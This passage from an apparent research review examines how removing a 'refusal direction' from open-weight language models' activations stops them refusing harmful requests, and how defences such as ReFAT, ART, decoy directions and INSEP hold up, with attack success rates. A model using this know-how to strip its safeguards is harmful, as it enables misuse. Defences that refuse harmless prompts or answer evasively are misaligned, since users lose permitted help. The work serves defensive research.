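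The remaining dispute is about how many directions someone must remove to stop a model from refusing. If a model bases every refusal on one weighted sum, removing the direction of that sum makes the sum zero for every request, so one direction is enough. When an experiment needs to remove several, either the model has more than one mechanism for refusal or the researchers have not found the best single direction. The results for Gemma 2 9B suggest that the difference in means was a poor choice of direction. Either explanation could account for the results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

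This count matters most for an attacker who can edit the model. Even five or seven directions would be a tiny part of an activation with thousands of dimensions, so premise 4 does not depend on refusal having exactly one direction. But removing more directions takes away more of what the model can represent, so the attack may do more damage to its other abilities.

### What would a nonlinear mechanism look like?

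In a truly nonlinear mechanism, the effect of one feature would depend on others. Suppose a model refuses whenever features $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. Harmful requests are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and harmless ones are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the two versions in each group are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in means. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can separate the groups either.

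But such a model could still pass the tests of removal and addition. Setting $a$ to zero ends every refusal, and adding (2, 2) makes the model refuse all four kinds of request. Passing these tests is therefore not enough to show that a mechanism is linear. Simple averages often yield a direction that works, which is better evidence of linearity because they would yield nothing in this example.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear, based on how activations are arranged in six small models. They reduced the activations to fewer dimensions with one linear and two nonlinear methods, then scored how well harmful and harmless prompts separated, where 0 means no separation and −1 means very strong separation. The linear method scored between −0.40 and −0.51, and the nonlinear methods scored between −0.60 and −0.89.

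This is weak evidence about refusal. The linear method keeps the directions along which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that distinguish harmful prompts. The nonlinear methods tend to pull neighbouring points into clusters, so we should expect them to show clearer groups. Separation between groups also does not show what causes the model to refuse.

An extended version of the paper by Piras and colleagues, *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), suggests that refusal may lie on a curved surface in activation space, as the days of the week lie on a circle. Their 16 related directions would fit this idea, but they would fit equally well with the directions sharing one component and each adding something different to it. The affine account of Marshall and colleagues departs much less from linearity, because it only moves the zero point.

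The best evidence for nonlinearity comes from features that act as backups for others. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for sets of features whose suppression made a model answer a harmful prompt. They succeeded on 33% of 861 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the features they suppressed, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were not active on the prompts to begin with.

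When the researchers left the inactive features alone, the number of successes fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, although suppressing an inactive feature should make no difference. These features probably switch on when others are suppressed and then help restore the refusal. A fixed weighted sum of the original features cannot describe this, because the importance of one feature depends on whether another is present.

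These backups are less clearly specific to refusal. Many seem to represent punctuation or programming syntax, and most of those in Llama activated on a marker at the start of the text. But strengthening the backups in Gemma made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced no such warnings, only an occasional stray "no".

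Prakash and colleagues also compared two ways of finding more features in Llama. One was a linear probe, and the other was a model that also takes account of pairs of features:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the last sum lets the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppressing the features that the linear probe ranked highest made Llama answer only 101 prompts, far fewer than with the pairwise model. But the researchers chose the pairwise model's features by their similarity to features they already knew to be important, and the linear probe's features only by the size of their weights. This gave the pairwise model an advantage, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of including interactions.

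Directional ablation succeeds even though it does not target backups. The backups may also act through the refusal direction, in which case ablation at every layer would erase whatever they added along it.

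## Why does refusal training use so few dimensions?

Chat models refuse requests about weapons, fraud, hate speech and privacy, yet a few directions control nearly all of these refusals. Labunets attributes this to the training data, in which refusals of very different requests tend to begin with the same word.

Trained models certainly open their refusals with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The safety training data are repetitive too, though some datasets are much more so than others. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the two-token sequences in the example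 answers were distinct in general instruction data, compared with 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% in three safety datasets.

### How one word becomes one direction

In imitation training, the loss for the first token $r$ of a refusal is $-\log p_r$, where $p_r$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. The model gets its probabilities by comparing the last layer's activation with a vector $w_k$ for every token $k$ it knows. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is therefore

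$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the activation should move towards $w_r$ and away from the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", $w_r$ is the same for every harmful prompt, whatever its topic.

Suppose that the tokens "I", "Sure", "Here" and "Unfortunately" have perpendicular vectors of length one. On one harmful prompt the model gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Here" 20%, and on another prompt the reverse. If both refusals in the training data begin with "I", the changes from training are (1, −0.8, −0.2, 0) and (1, −0.2, −0.8, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.79. If the second refusal begins with "Unfortunately", its change is (0, −0.2, −0.8, 1) and the similarity falls to 0.19. Over many examples with the same opening, the shared part of the changes adds up, while the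 parts that differ between prompts partly cancel.

However, training changes activations only indirectly, by adjusting the weights. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the activation by about $-\eta J J^\top g$, where $J$ is the matrix of the activation's derivatives with respect to the weights. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt and can turn the change away from the direction of $g$, so we need experiments to tell whether the shared direction survives.

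### Stable rank and the first token

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and calculates its stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}.$$

Stable rank is a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. The first is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the second is the largest part of that sum that lies along any one direction. A matrix with parallel rows has a stable rank of 1, and a matrix with two perpendicular rows of equal length has a stable rank of 2. If one of two perpendicular rows is ten times as long as the other, the stable rank is (100 + 1)/100 = 1.01, so a much weaker second direction barely raises it.

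A short lemma connects this measure to the wording of refusals. Give each of $N$ refusals a row with a 1 in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. The squares add up to $N$. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular, and the most that lies along one direction is the count of the commonest first token. If $f_{\max}$ is that token's share of the refusals, then

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{N}{\text{count of the commonest first token}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}.$$

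If 80 refusals all open the same way, the stable rank is 1. If 60 of the 80 share an opening, it is 80/60 = 1.33, even if the other 20 all open differently. With 16 openings used five times each, it is 16. Adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform dataset therefore barely changes the stable rank. In the test by Qi and colleagues, both of Llama 2's usual openings start with "I", so at least 96.1% of its first tokens were "I" and their stable rank was at most 1/0.961 = 1.04.

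The lemma covers only the target words. The gradients also depend on the model's predictions and then pass back through the layers. If one matrix carried the gradients of all prompts back, and it stretched no direction more than $\kappa$ times as much as any other, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$. Real layers treat each prompt differently, and even the best shared matrix that Labunets fitted between layers 15 and 7 of a small model had a $\kappa$ of about 15, which would allow a change of more than 200-fold. But in nine tests with different numbers of openings, the stable rank of the gradients grew by a factor of only 1.9 to 2.5 on the way back.

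### What happened in a small model

Labunets ran the experiments on the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. The untuned version refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and removing its difference-in-means direction had a negligible effect. After imitation training, the model refused nearly all of the prompts, and removing the direction ended some of the refusals. In versions from later stages, removing it ended more of them, although the direction had barely changed.

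The direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in an untuned model, as Arditi and colleagues found, before it controls refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared untuned and trained versions of larger models. The refusal direction differed between the two versions, while the direction for whether a statement is true stayed much the same. A refusal direction from the trained model worked in the untuned one, but one from the untuned model worked poorly in the trained one. Training seems to create a new refusal signal, or greatly change an old one, while parts of the untuned model can already respond to that signal.

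Labunets next took single small training steps on the finished OLMo model and recorded how the activations moved. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The stable rank of these movements was between 1 and 3, as was the stable rank of the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the harmless average. The main axis of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 at layer 7.

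These measurements are weaker evidence about where the direction came from. The finished model already had a refusal direction, so a push to refuse more might well follow that direction however it arose. A stable rank of 2 also doesn't mean that refusal has two directions. The stable rank is also about 2 if every harmful prompt shifts the activation by the same amount in one direction, and differences between prompts, as large as that shift, are scattered over many other directions.

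Two experiments tested whether varied openings make removal harder. In the first, Labunets did no training and chose sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in a public dataset began with 1 to 16 different tokens. When a set had more openings, its stable rank was higher and removing the direction produced less harmful output. But the sets contained different prompts, so a wider range of topics might explain both results. The model's own refusals were also much more uniform than those in the dataset.

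The second experiment kept the prompts fixed. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks and kept more of their refusals after Labunets removed the difference in means. At the most vulnerable point in training, removing it lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

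That is a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions. This is the best evidence that openings affect vulnerability, but it comes from one small model that had already been through refusal training. Labunets calculated each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker, and removed only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over four directions, an attacker might remove all four. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

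### Only a few tokens deep

The focus on first tokens goes back to June 2024, when Qi and colleagues described "shallow safety alignment." They compared the token probabilities of chat models and their untuned versions at each position in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

The first few words of an answer also largely determine whether it is harmful. Untuned Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For untuned Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them refuse by teaching only the opening. Such training often fails when an answer starts differently. The chat version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 42%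 of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and in 57% when the first forty were.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) why refusal training mostly changes the opening of an answer. Training pushes up the right token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 2% at the start of an answer, the push is 0.98. If a later word of the refusal already has a probability of 95%, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Their theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 50%, so the real effect is milder.

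Labunets's derivation covers only imitation, but Lyu and colleagues extend their argument to preference optimization. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning also concentrates gradients on early tokens, partly because they influence every later prediction.

Refusals that all open the same way could make refusal training both shallow, meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and low-dimensional, meaning that it uses few directions in activation space. The training signal is strongest at the first token and pushes the model the same way there for every prompt. But a model could keep checking for harm throughout its answer and still use the same direction each time, so fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other.

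Developers can make safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This cut the 57% rate to 4.5%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and proposes spreading the change over an assessment of the request that the model writes before deciding whether to answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports large changes that persist through the reasoning and the final answer.

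### Habit or necessity?

Some concentration is unavoidable, because a model eventually has to choose how its answer starts. Apart from a constant, its preference for "I" over "Sure" at the last layer is

$$(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})^\top h,$$

which is the activation's component along one direction, multiplied by a fixed number. This holds however developers train the model. It also fits with the result of Joad and colleagues that adding any of eleven different refusal directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused.

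But a yes-or-no decision can have many inputs. If a fire alarm has ten detectors that can each set it off, disabling one leaves nine. A model could likewise have several mechanisms that each suffice for a refusal. Removing a direction close to the output could still prevent refusal, just as cutting the wire to the bell would silence the alarm. In OLMo, however, directions from layers 7 to 10 of 16 worked best, and those from later layers were less effective.

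Ordinary refusal training does not encourage such backups, because its loss is equally low whether one mechanism produces the refusal or ten do. Using one mechanism for all harmful requests may have an advantage, since it could also cover kinds of harm missing from the training data. Low dimension therefore seems nearly unavoidable in the final choice of words, while in the earlier processing it seems to be more a result of how models are trained.

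Models can learn to refuse most harmful requests without a stock opening. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained untuned models on 256 harmful prompts, with answers that explained what was wrong with the request. They either kept or deleted the refusal that opened each answer. Without the opening, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set and 6% in another, compared with 2% in both when the opening was kept. It also answered 71% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 39% with the opening. Using 15 different openings raised the 39% only to 55%. Even putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the 71% to 44%, which suggests that repeating an opening makes the model answer fewer harmless questions, whatever the opening means. Kim and Kim did not measure refusal directions, so their results don't show whether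 these models would be harder to edit.

Making a model more robust does not necessarily add dimensions either. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B against optimized prompts that they kept updating. At first the model resisted every attack in a fixed test set, but it also refused every harmless prompt in a test of over-refusal. As it became more willing to answer, some attacks succeeded again. The best direction for controlling refusal moved from a late layer to an early one. But the effective rank, another measure of how many directions a set of vectors fills, stayed near 1.24.

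Training designed to create several refusal directions has had more success. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each of three models had four to six directions that, when added one at a time, made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. Ordinary models also have several directions that can cause refusals, so the harder test is whether a model still refuses after some of its directions are removed.

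## Can a model be trained so that removing the direction no longer works?

Developers have known since 2024 that removing one direction can stop a model from refusing, so newer models might resist removal better. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young compared the older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He used an automated search to look for the most effective edit to each model within a fixed budget, then used a judge model to count how many of 972 new harmful prompts the edited model still refused.

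After refusal directions were removed, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point fewer and 37 points more of these prompts than the older one. With a method that edits the weights without using a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points fewer to 34 points more. Of the increases, only OLMo's after direction removal clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase after direction removal came from a single collection of requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma refused fewer prompts than the older one.

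Even a real increase would not show that safety training had improved. Some models rescale the output of each part of a layer before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of a removed direction. Later layers may also compensate for an edit, though Young did not measure this. An attacker with a larger budget might remove more refusals. Ordinary development has therefore not reliably made removal harder, but several research groups have trained or edited models specifically to resist it.

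### Training under simulated removal

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust by attacking them while they learn. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to the refusal direction. Their method, ReFAT, removes the direction from a model's activations on a random share $q$ of the harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. For a harmful prompt with activations $H$ and a refusal $y$, the loss is on average

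$$-q \log p(y \mid H_{-\hat{r}}) - (1-q) \log p(y \mid H),$$

where $H_{-\hat{r}}$ stands for the activations without the direction. A model that bases its refusals on this direction alone does badly on the first term, so training pushes it to find another basis. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT calculates a new difference in means every few steps. It also trains the model on helpful answers to harmless prompts.

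ReFAT takes little compute because it uses one known direction instead of searching for the most damaging change. It needs about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt) than ordinary fine-tuning, while training against optimized prompts needed more than 2,500 times as many. To justify skipping the search, Yu and colleagues compared refusal directions with 99 random vectors of the same length. Directions from the last few layers undermined refusal more than nearly all the random vectors did. But random vectors are a weak baseline, so this does not show that the refusal direction is close to the worst possible change.

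Yu and colleagues then tested the trained models by removing the direction, using the correction for the harmless average that Marshall and colleagues recommend. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary refusal training on the same prompts | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

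MMLU scores changed by less than one point. With the direction removed, the ReFAT version of Llama 3 often began its answers in a friendly, compliant tone but then declined, so its refusals did not depend entirely on the first few words, unlike those of models with shallow safety training.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates an edit to the weights instead, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. ART is designed to look for the layer where removing the direction makes harmful answers most likely. Training then makes those answers unlikely in the edited model, while a second loss term preserves refusals in the unedited one. Attack success fell from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are higher than ReFAT's partly because the test was harsher, counting an attack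 on a request as successful if any of up to 96 edits produced a harmful answer. The defence also made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless prompts, up from none.

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training in whatever way does the most harm, without singling out the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that it concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B, although they had expected the opposite. They measured how activations differed between 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. After the training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with about 54% in the ordinary chat model. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

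After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful prompts and the ordinary model refused 20.4%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the training may have made no difference to this attack. The direction from the model with latent adversarial training also worked better than the other models' own directions at stopping those models from refusing. Training against general disturbances may therefore have produced a cleaner refusal direction instead of teaching the model to refuse without one. A third model, trained with disturbances to the token vectors at its input, kept 38.1% of its refusals, so the result does not extend to every kind of adversarial training.

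### Longer refusals

Another approach changes the answers the model is trained on. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suggest that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal in the activations, which makes the signal easy to find and remove. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer answers that describe the topic neutrally, then refuse, then explain why the request is unethical. They added 5,711 ordinary prompts and answers to keep the models useful.

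| Model | Ordinary model: refusals before and after removal | With longer refusals: before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The refusal rate fell by at most 9.1 percentage points with the defence and by 78 to 80 points without it. This fits Labunets's explanation of low-dimensional refusal, because answers that start by describing their topic begin with different words for different requests, much like the varied refusal openings in Labunets's experiments.

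The scoring may make the defence look better than it is. A judge model sorted the answers into safe and unsafe, and a neutral description of phishing is safe even without a refusal. Some of the answers counted as refusals may therefore be only harmless introductions.

Removing the direction also did more damage to the defended models. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its answers became incoherent. Leaving an attacker with a worse model is a benefit of the defence, but incoherent answers can also be mistaken for safe ones. Like Labunets, Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so removing several together might still work.

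### Decoy directions

An attacker has to estimate the refusal direction before removing it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) corrupts this estimate and leaves the model's refusal mechanism unchanged. The method alters a few little-used neurons so that they add a large vector perpendicular to the refusal direction when a prompt is harmful. The attacker's difference-in-means estimate then points mostly along this decoy vector.

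Suppose that an activation has two numbers, one for refusal and one for the decoy, and that the averages are (3, 30) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones. The attacker's direction $\hat{d}$ is then about (0.1, 0.995). Its overlap with the true refusal direction $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ is

$$\hat{r}^\top \hat{d} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 30^2}} \approx 0.1.$$

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this result for attackers who remove several directions. The overlap is at most the strength of the refusal signal in the attacker's data divided by the strength of the weakest direction the attacker selects. Strong decoys keep the overlap small by making that weakest direction stronger.

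A small overlap is not enough to protect refusal, though. Removing $\hat{d}$ from the activation (3, 0), which contains no decoy, lowers the refusal number by only 1%. But removing it from (3, 30) sets both numbers to zero, because the whole activation lies along $\hat{d}$. If the decoy always rose in proportion to the refusal signal, the attacker would find the wrong direction, but removing that direction would still remove the refusal signal.

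This may explain why random perpendicular decoys lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. When the researchers optimized the decoys to keep the model's output the same under simulated removal, the rate fell to 1.8%. It was also below 10% in five other model families. Each optimization run takes about two minutes on one GPU and leaves nearly all the model's weights unchanged.

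Protecting against the removal of several directions means making each decoy weaker. If the decoys' total strength is fixed at $B$, each of $k$ equally strong decoys has a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. In one test, attacks on a defence built around one strong decoy direction succeeded 4% of the time when the attacker removed one direction and 39% of the time when the attacker removed sixteen. Using four groups of decoy neurons instead of one gave more protection against the removal of many directions, but raised the success rate of attacks that removed a single direction from 10% to 27%.

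### Making the two groups overlap

A decoy covers the difference between harmful and harmless activations with a larger one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to shrink the difference itself. Let $p$ be an activation's component along the difference in means. They define the separability of the two groups at a layer as

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}.$$

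The numerator is the squared gap between the two averages, and the denominator is the sum of the variances within each group. If the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.25, then $d = 4/0.5 = 8$, and the groups barely overlap. If training moves the averages to 1.1 and 1.0 and raises each variance to 0.5, then $d = 0.01/1 = 0.01$, and the groups are almost indistinguishable along this direction. Without the denominator, the model could reduce $d$ by making all its activations smaller, which would shrink the gap without making the groups overlap more.

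A model could also lower $d$ by treating harmful and harmless requests alike, so the training loss includes three terms that preserve behaviour:

$$L = \lambda_d \frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C + \lambda_p P.$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. $R$ is low when the model keeps its original refusals, $C$ when it keeps its original answers to harmless prompts, and $P$ when it refuses even after its answer has begun with compliant words. At every step, INSEP recalculates the direction and selects the prompts on which the two groups are still easiest to separate, so training concentrates on the remaining difference.

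In Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the squared distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts from 5.06 to 0.05. Before training, a random harmful prompt had a larger component along the direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards this fell to 48.8%, about chance level. Yet a different weighted sum of the same activations still ranked the prompts correctly 99.9% of the time. The model therefore still represented the distinction linearly, but the difference in means no longer captured it.

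Brugere and colleagues tested whether an attacker could remove the better separator instead. A classifier scored answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied with a harmful request. Removing the better separator gave a score of only 0.036 in the defended model and 0.395 in the undefended model, where removing the difference in means gave 0.540. This separator already distinguished the prompts at the first layer of the undefended model, so it probably reflects their content more than the decision to refuse.

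### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences against five attacks, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights. The first removes the difference in means, the second makes the affine version of that edit, the third removes several directions found with a self-organizing map, and the fourth searches automatically for the most effective edit. The fifth attack, prefilling, supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

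A harm score alone can make a broken model look safe, because meaningless text does not help anyone do harm. The benchmark therefore uses a composite score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

Harm is the average over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of answers that are well formed, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The composite uses the lowest of the three behaviour scores, so good grammar cannot make up for evasive answers. The undefended Qwen 2.5 7B has an average harm of 0.504, refuses 5.1% of harmless prompts and by definition keeps its full MMLU score, so its composite is 0.496 × 0.949 × 1 ≈ 0.47.

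The table gives the results for that model. Circuit breakers defend a model by disrupting the activations that lead to harmful answers. Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning, and AMRA disguises the activations that signal refusal.

| Defence on Qwen 2.5 7B | Composite | Harm after removing the difference in means | Average harm over five attacks | Lowest behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
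| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.936 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.160 | 0.351 | 0.942 |
| Booster | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.382 | 0.949 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.608 | 0.355 | 0.833 |
| No defence | 0.471 | 0.801 | 0.504 | 0.949 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.459 | 0.797 | 0.517 | 0.950 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.527 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.734 | 0.696 | 0.961 |

AMRA would rank first on harm alone, but barely half of its answers addressed the question. Low harm scores also came with less useful answers on other models. Latent adversarial training had a harm score of 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but it made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts. Circuit breakers scored 0.011 on Mistral 7B, but more than a third of the answers were incoherent.

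ART's failures were subtler. Its version of Llama 3.2 1B answered 163 of 500 harmful prompts evasively, with replies such as "I'm not sure what you're asking". When the researchers asked the model to continue, none of these 163 conversations produced a harmful answer. But the model was also evasive about harmless questions.

The composite averaged 0.799 for INSEP, 0.563 for circuit breakers, 0.556 for ART and 0.469 with no defence across the eight models. When Brugere and colleagues counted only the most harmful attack on each model, INSEP fell to 0.741 and ART to 0.403. INSEP also had weaknesses. Its harm scores on Mistral 7B ranged from 0.231 to 0.373, and it made Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refuse about 22% of harmless prompts.

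Overlapping activations explain only part of INSEP's score. Without the separability term and the selection of easily separated prompts, the composite score on Qwen 2.5 7B was still 0.692, compared with 0.878 for the full method in the same experiment. Harm after removing the difference in means was 0.430 without these two parts and 0.052 with them. A substantial share of the protection therefore comes from training the model to keep refusing, including after a compliant opening, while the two separability parts provide most of the remaining protection against removal.

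INSEP's developers designed and ran the benchmark, which may have favoured their method. INSEP trains against prefilling, one of the five attacks, and the prompts used to estimate directions came largely from the same collections as its training data. When the developers checked the results without prefilling, INSEP's average composite was 0.789 and ART's was 0.540, although ART was slightly ahead on Mistral 7B. When they estimated the direction from an unrelated collection on Llama 3.2 1B, the harm score was 0.033.

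They also searched 100 settings each for INSEP and four of the other defences on Qwen 2.5 7B. The best composite among the four was 0.763, still below the 0.864 that INSEP reached without a search. Poor default settings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but this search does not replace a test by an outside group.

### Why did ReFAT do worse than no defence?

ReFAT's 0.291 is hard to reconcile with the large improvements that Yu and colleagues reported. In the benchmark, it lowered harm after removing the difference in means only from 0.801 to 0.734. It also raised harm under prefilling, an attack that does not remove any direction, from 0.101 to 0.528. This training seems to have weakened the model's refusals in general.

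One possible cause is the implementation. Brugere and colleagues had no public code for ReFAT, so they rebuilt it from the paper and trained it on different data. Searching over settings raised ReFAT's composite score only to 0.398, but the search did not include other training data.

How well ReFAT works may also depend on the model. Muhamed and colleagues trained several models with ReFAT and then removed their refusal directions. Attack success was 8.4% on Qwen 3 8B, down from 90.7% without a defence. It was 57.6% on Mistral 7B, down from 86.3%, and 52.9% on GLM-4 9B, down from 87.0%. Yu and colleagues had reported 21.1% on a Mistral 7B model.

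The type of attack also makes a large difference. Muhamed and colleagues tested an existing public version of Llama 3 8B trained with ReFAT. Simple removal succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, which supports the original claim. An automated search for the best weight edit succeeded on 85.3%, close to the 88.7% without a defence. The ReFAT version also answered only 60% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 95% for the original model, so some of its resistance to simple removal may be general reluctance to answer.

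ReFAT thus seems to protect some models against the kind of removal it simulates, but not against a stronger search. This doesn't explain its poor result against simple removal on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is probably due to the rebuilt training or the model itself.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can also recalculate the direction after each edit to a defended model. Muhamed and colleagues did this for up to eight rounds, each time removing the new difference in means along with the earlier ones. On Llama 3 8B, the highest attack success rate in any round was 65% against decoys, 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers. RepBend, which reshapes activations during training, was the best defence they tested, at 58%.

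These attacks made the models worse at conversation, which Muhamed and colleagues scored on a ten-point scale. The original model scored 7.9. After eight rounds, the model with decoys scored 5.8 and the one with ReFAT scored 4.0. The defences therefore made removing refusal more damaging to the model, even where they did not prevent it.

INSEP has a related weakness because its standard version makes activations overlap only at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, the worst harm score rose to 0.328 when the attacker could also estimate directions at the four preceding tokens. Training INSEP on all five tokens lowered the score to 0.133, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model.

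A more serious gap in the evidence is that no attacker in the benchmark optimized a direction on the defended model. The automated search adjusted how it applied its edit but still started from differences in means. The gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues does not need the two groups of activations to have different averages. If such a search found an effective direction in a model with INSEP, the defence would only have hidden the direction from simpler methods. A failed search would be much better evidence that no single direction controls refusal any longer. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder but does not rule out every attack.

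They also compared removal attacks with harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B. INSEP lowered the harm score under the strongest removal attack from 0.832 to 0.146. But after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it, and no other defence did much better.

This comparison comes close to isolating how much an easily found refusal direction helps attackers. Without one, attacks that remove a direction became much less effective, but fine-tuning attacks worked almost as well as before.

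### Defences against fine-tuning can fail against removal

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Kuo and colleagues studied two defences that other researchers had built to withstand harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM links harmful and useful learning, so that fine-tuning the model on harmful answers damages its general abilities.

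Neither SEAM nor TAR included removal of a refusal direction in its training. On Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, removing a refusal direction raised attack success from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three sets of harmful requests. With TAR, attack success rose from 5% to 26% on one set and from 4% to 62% on another.

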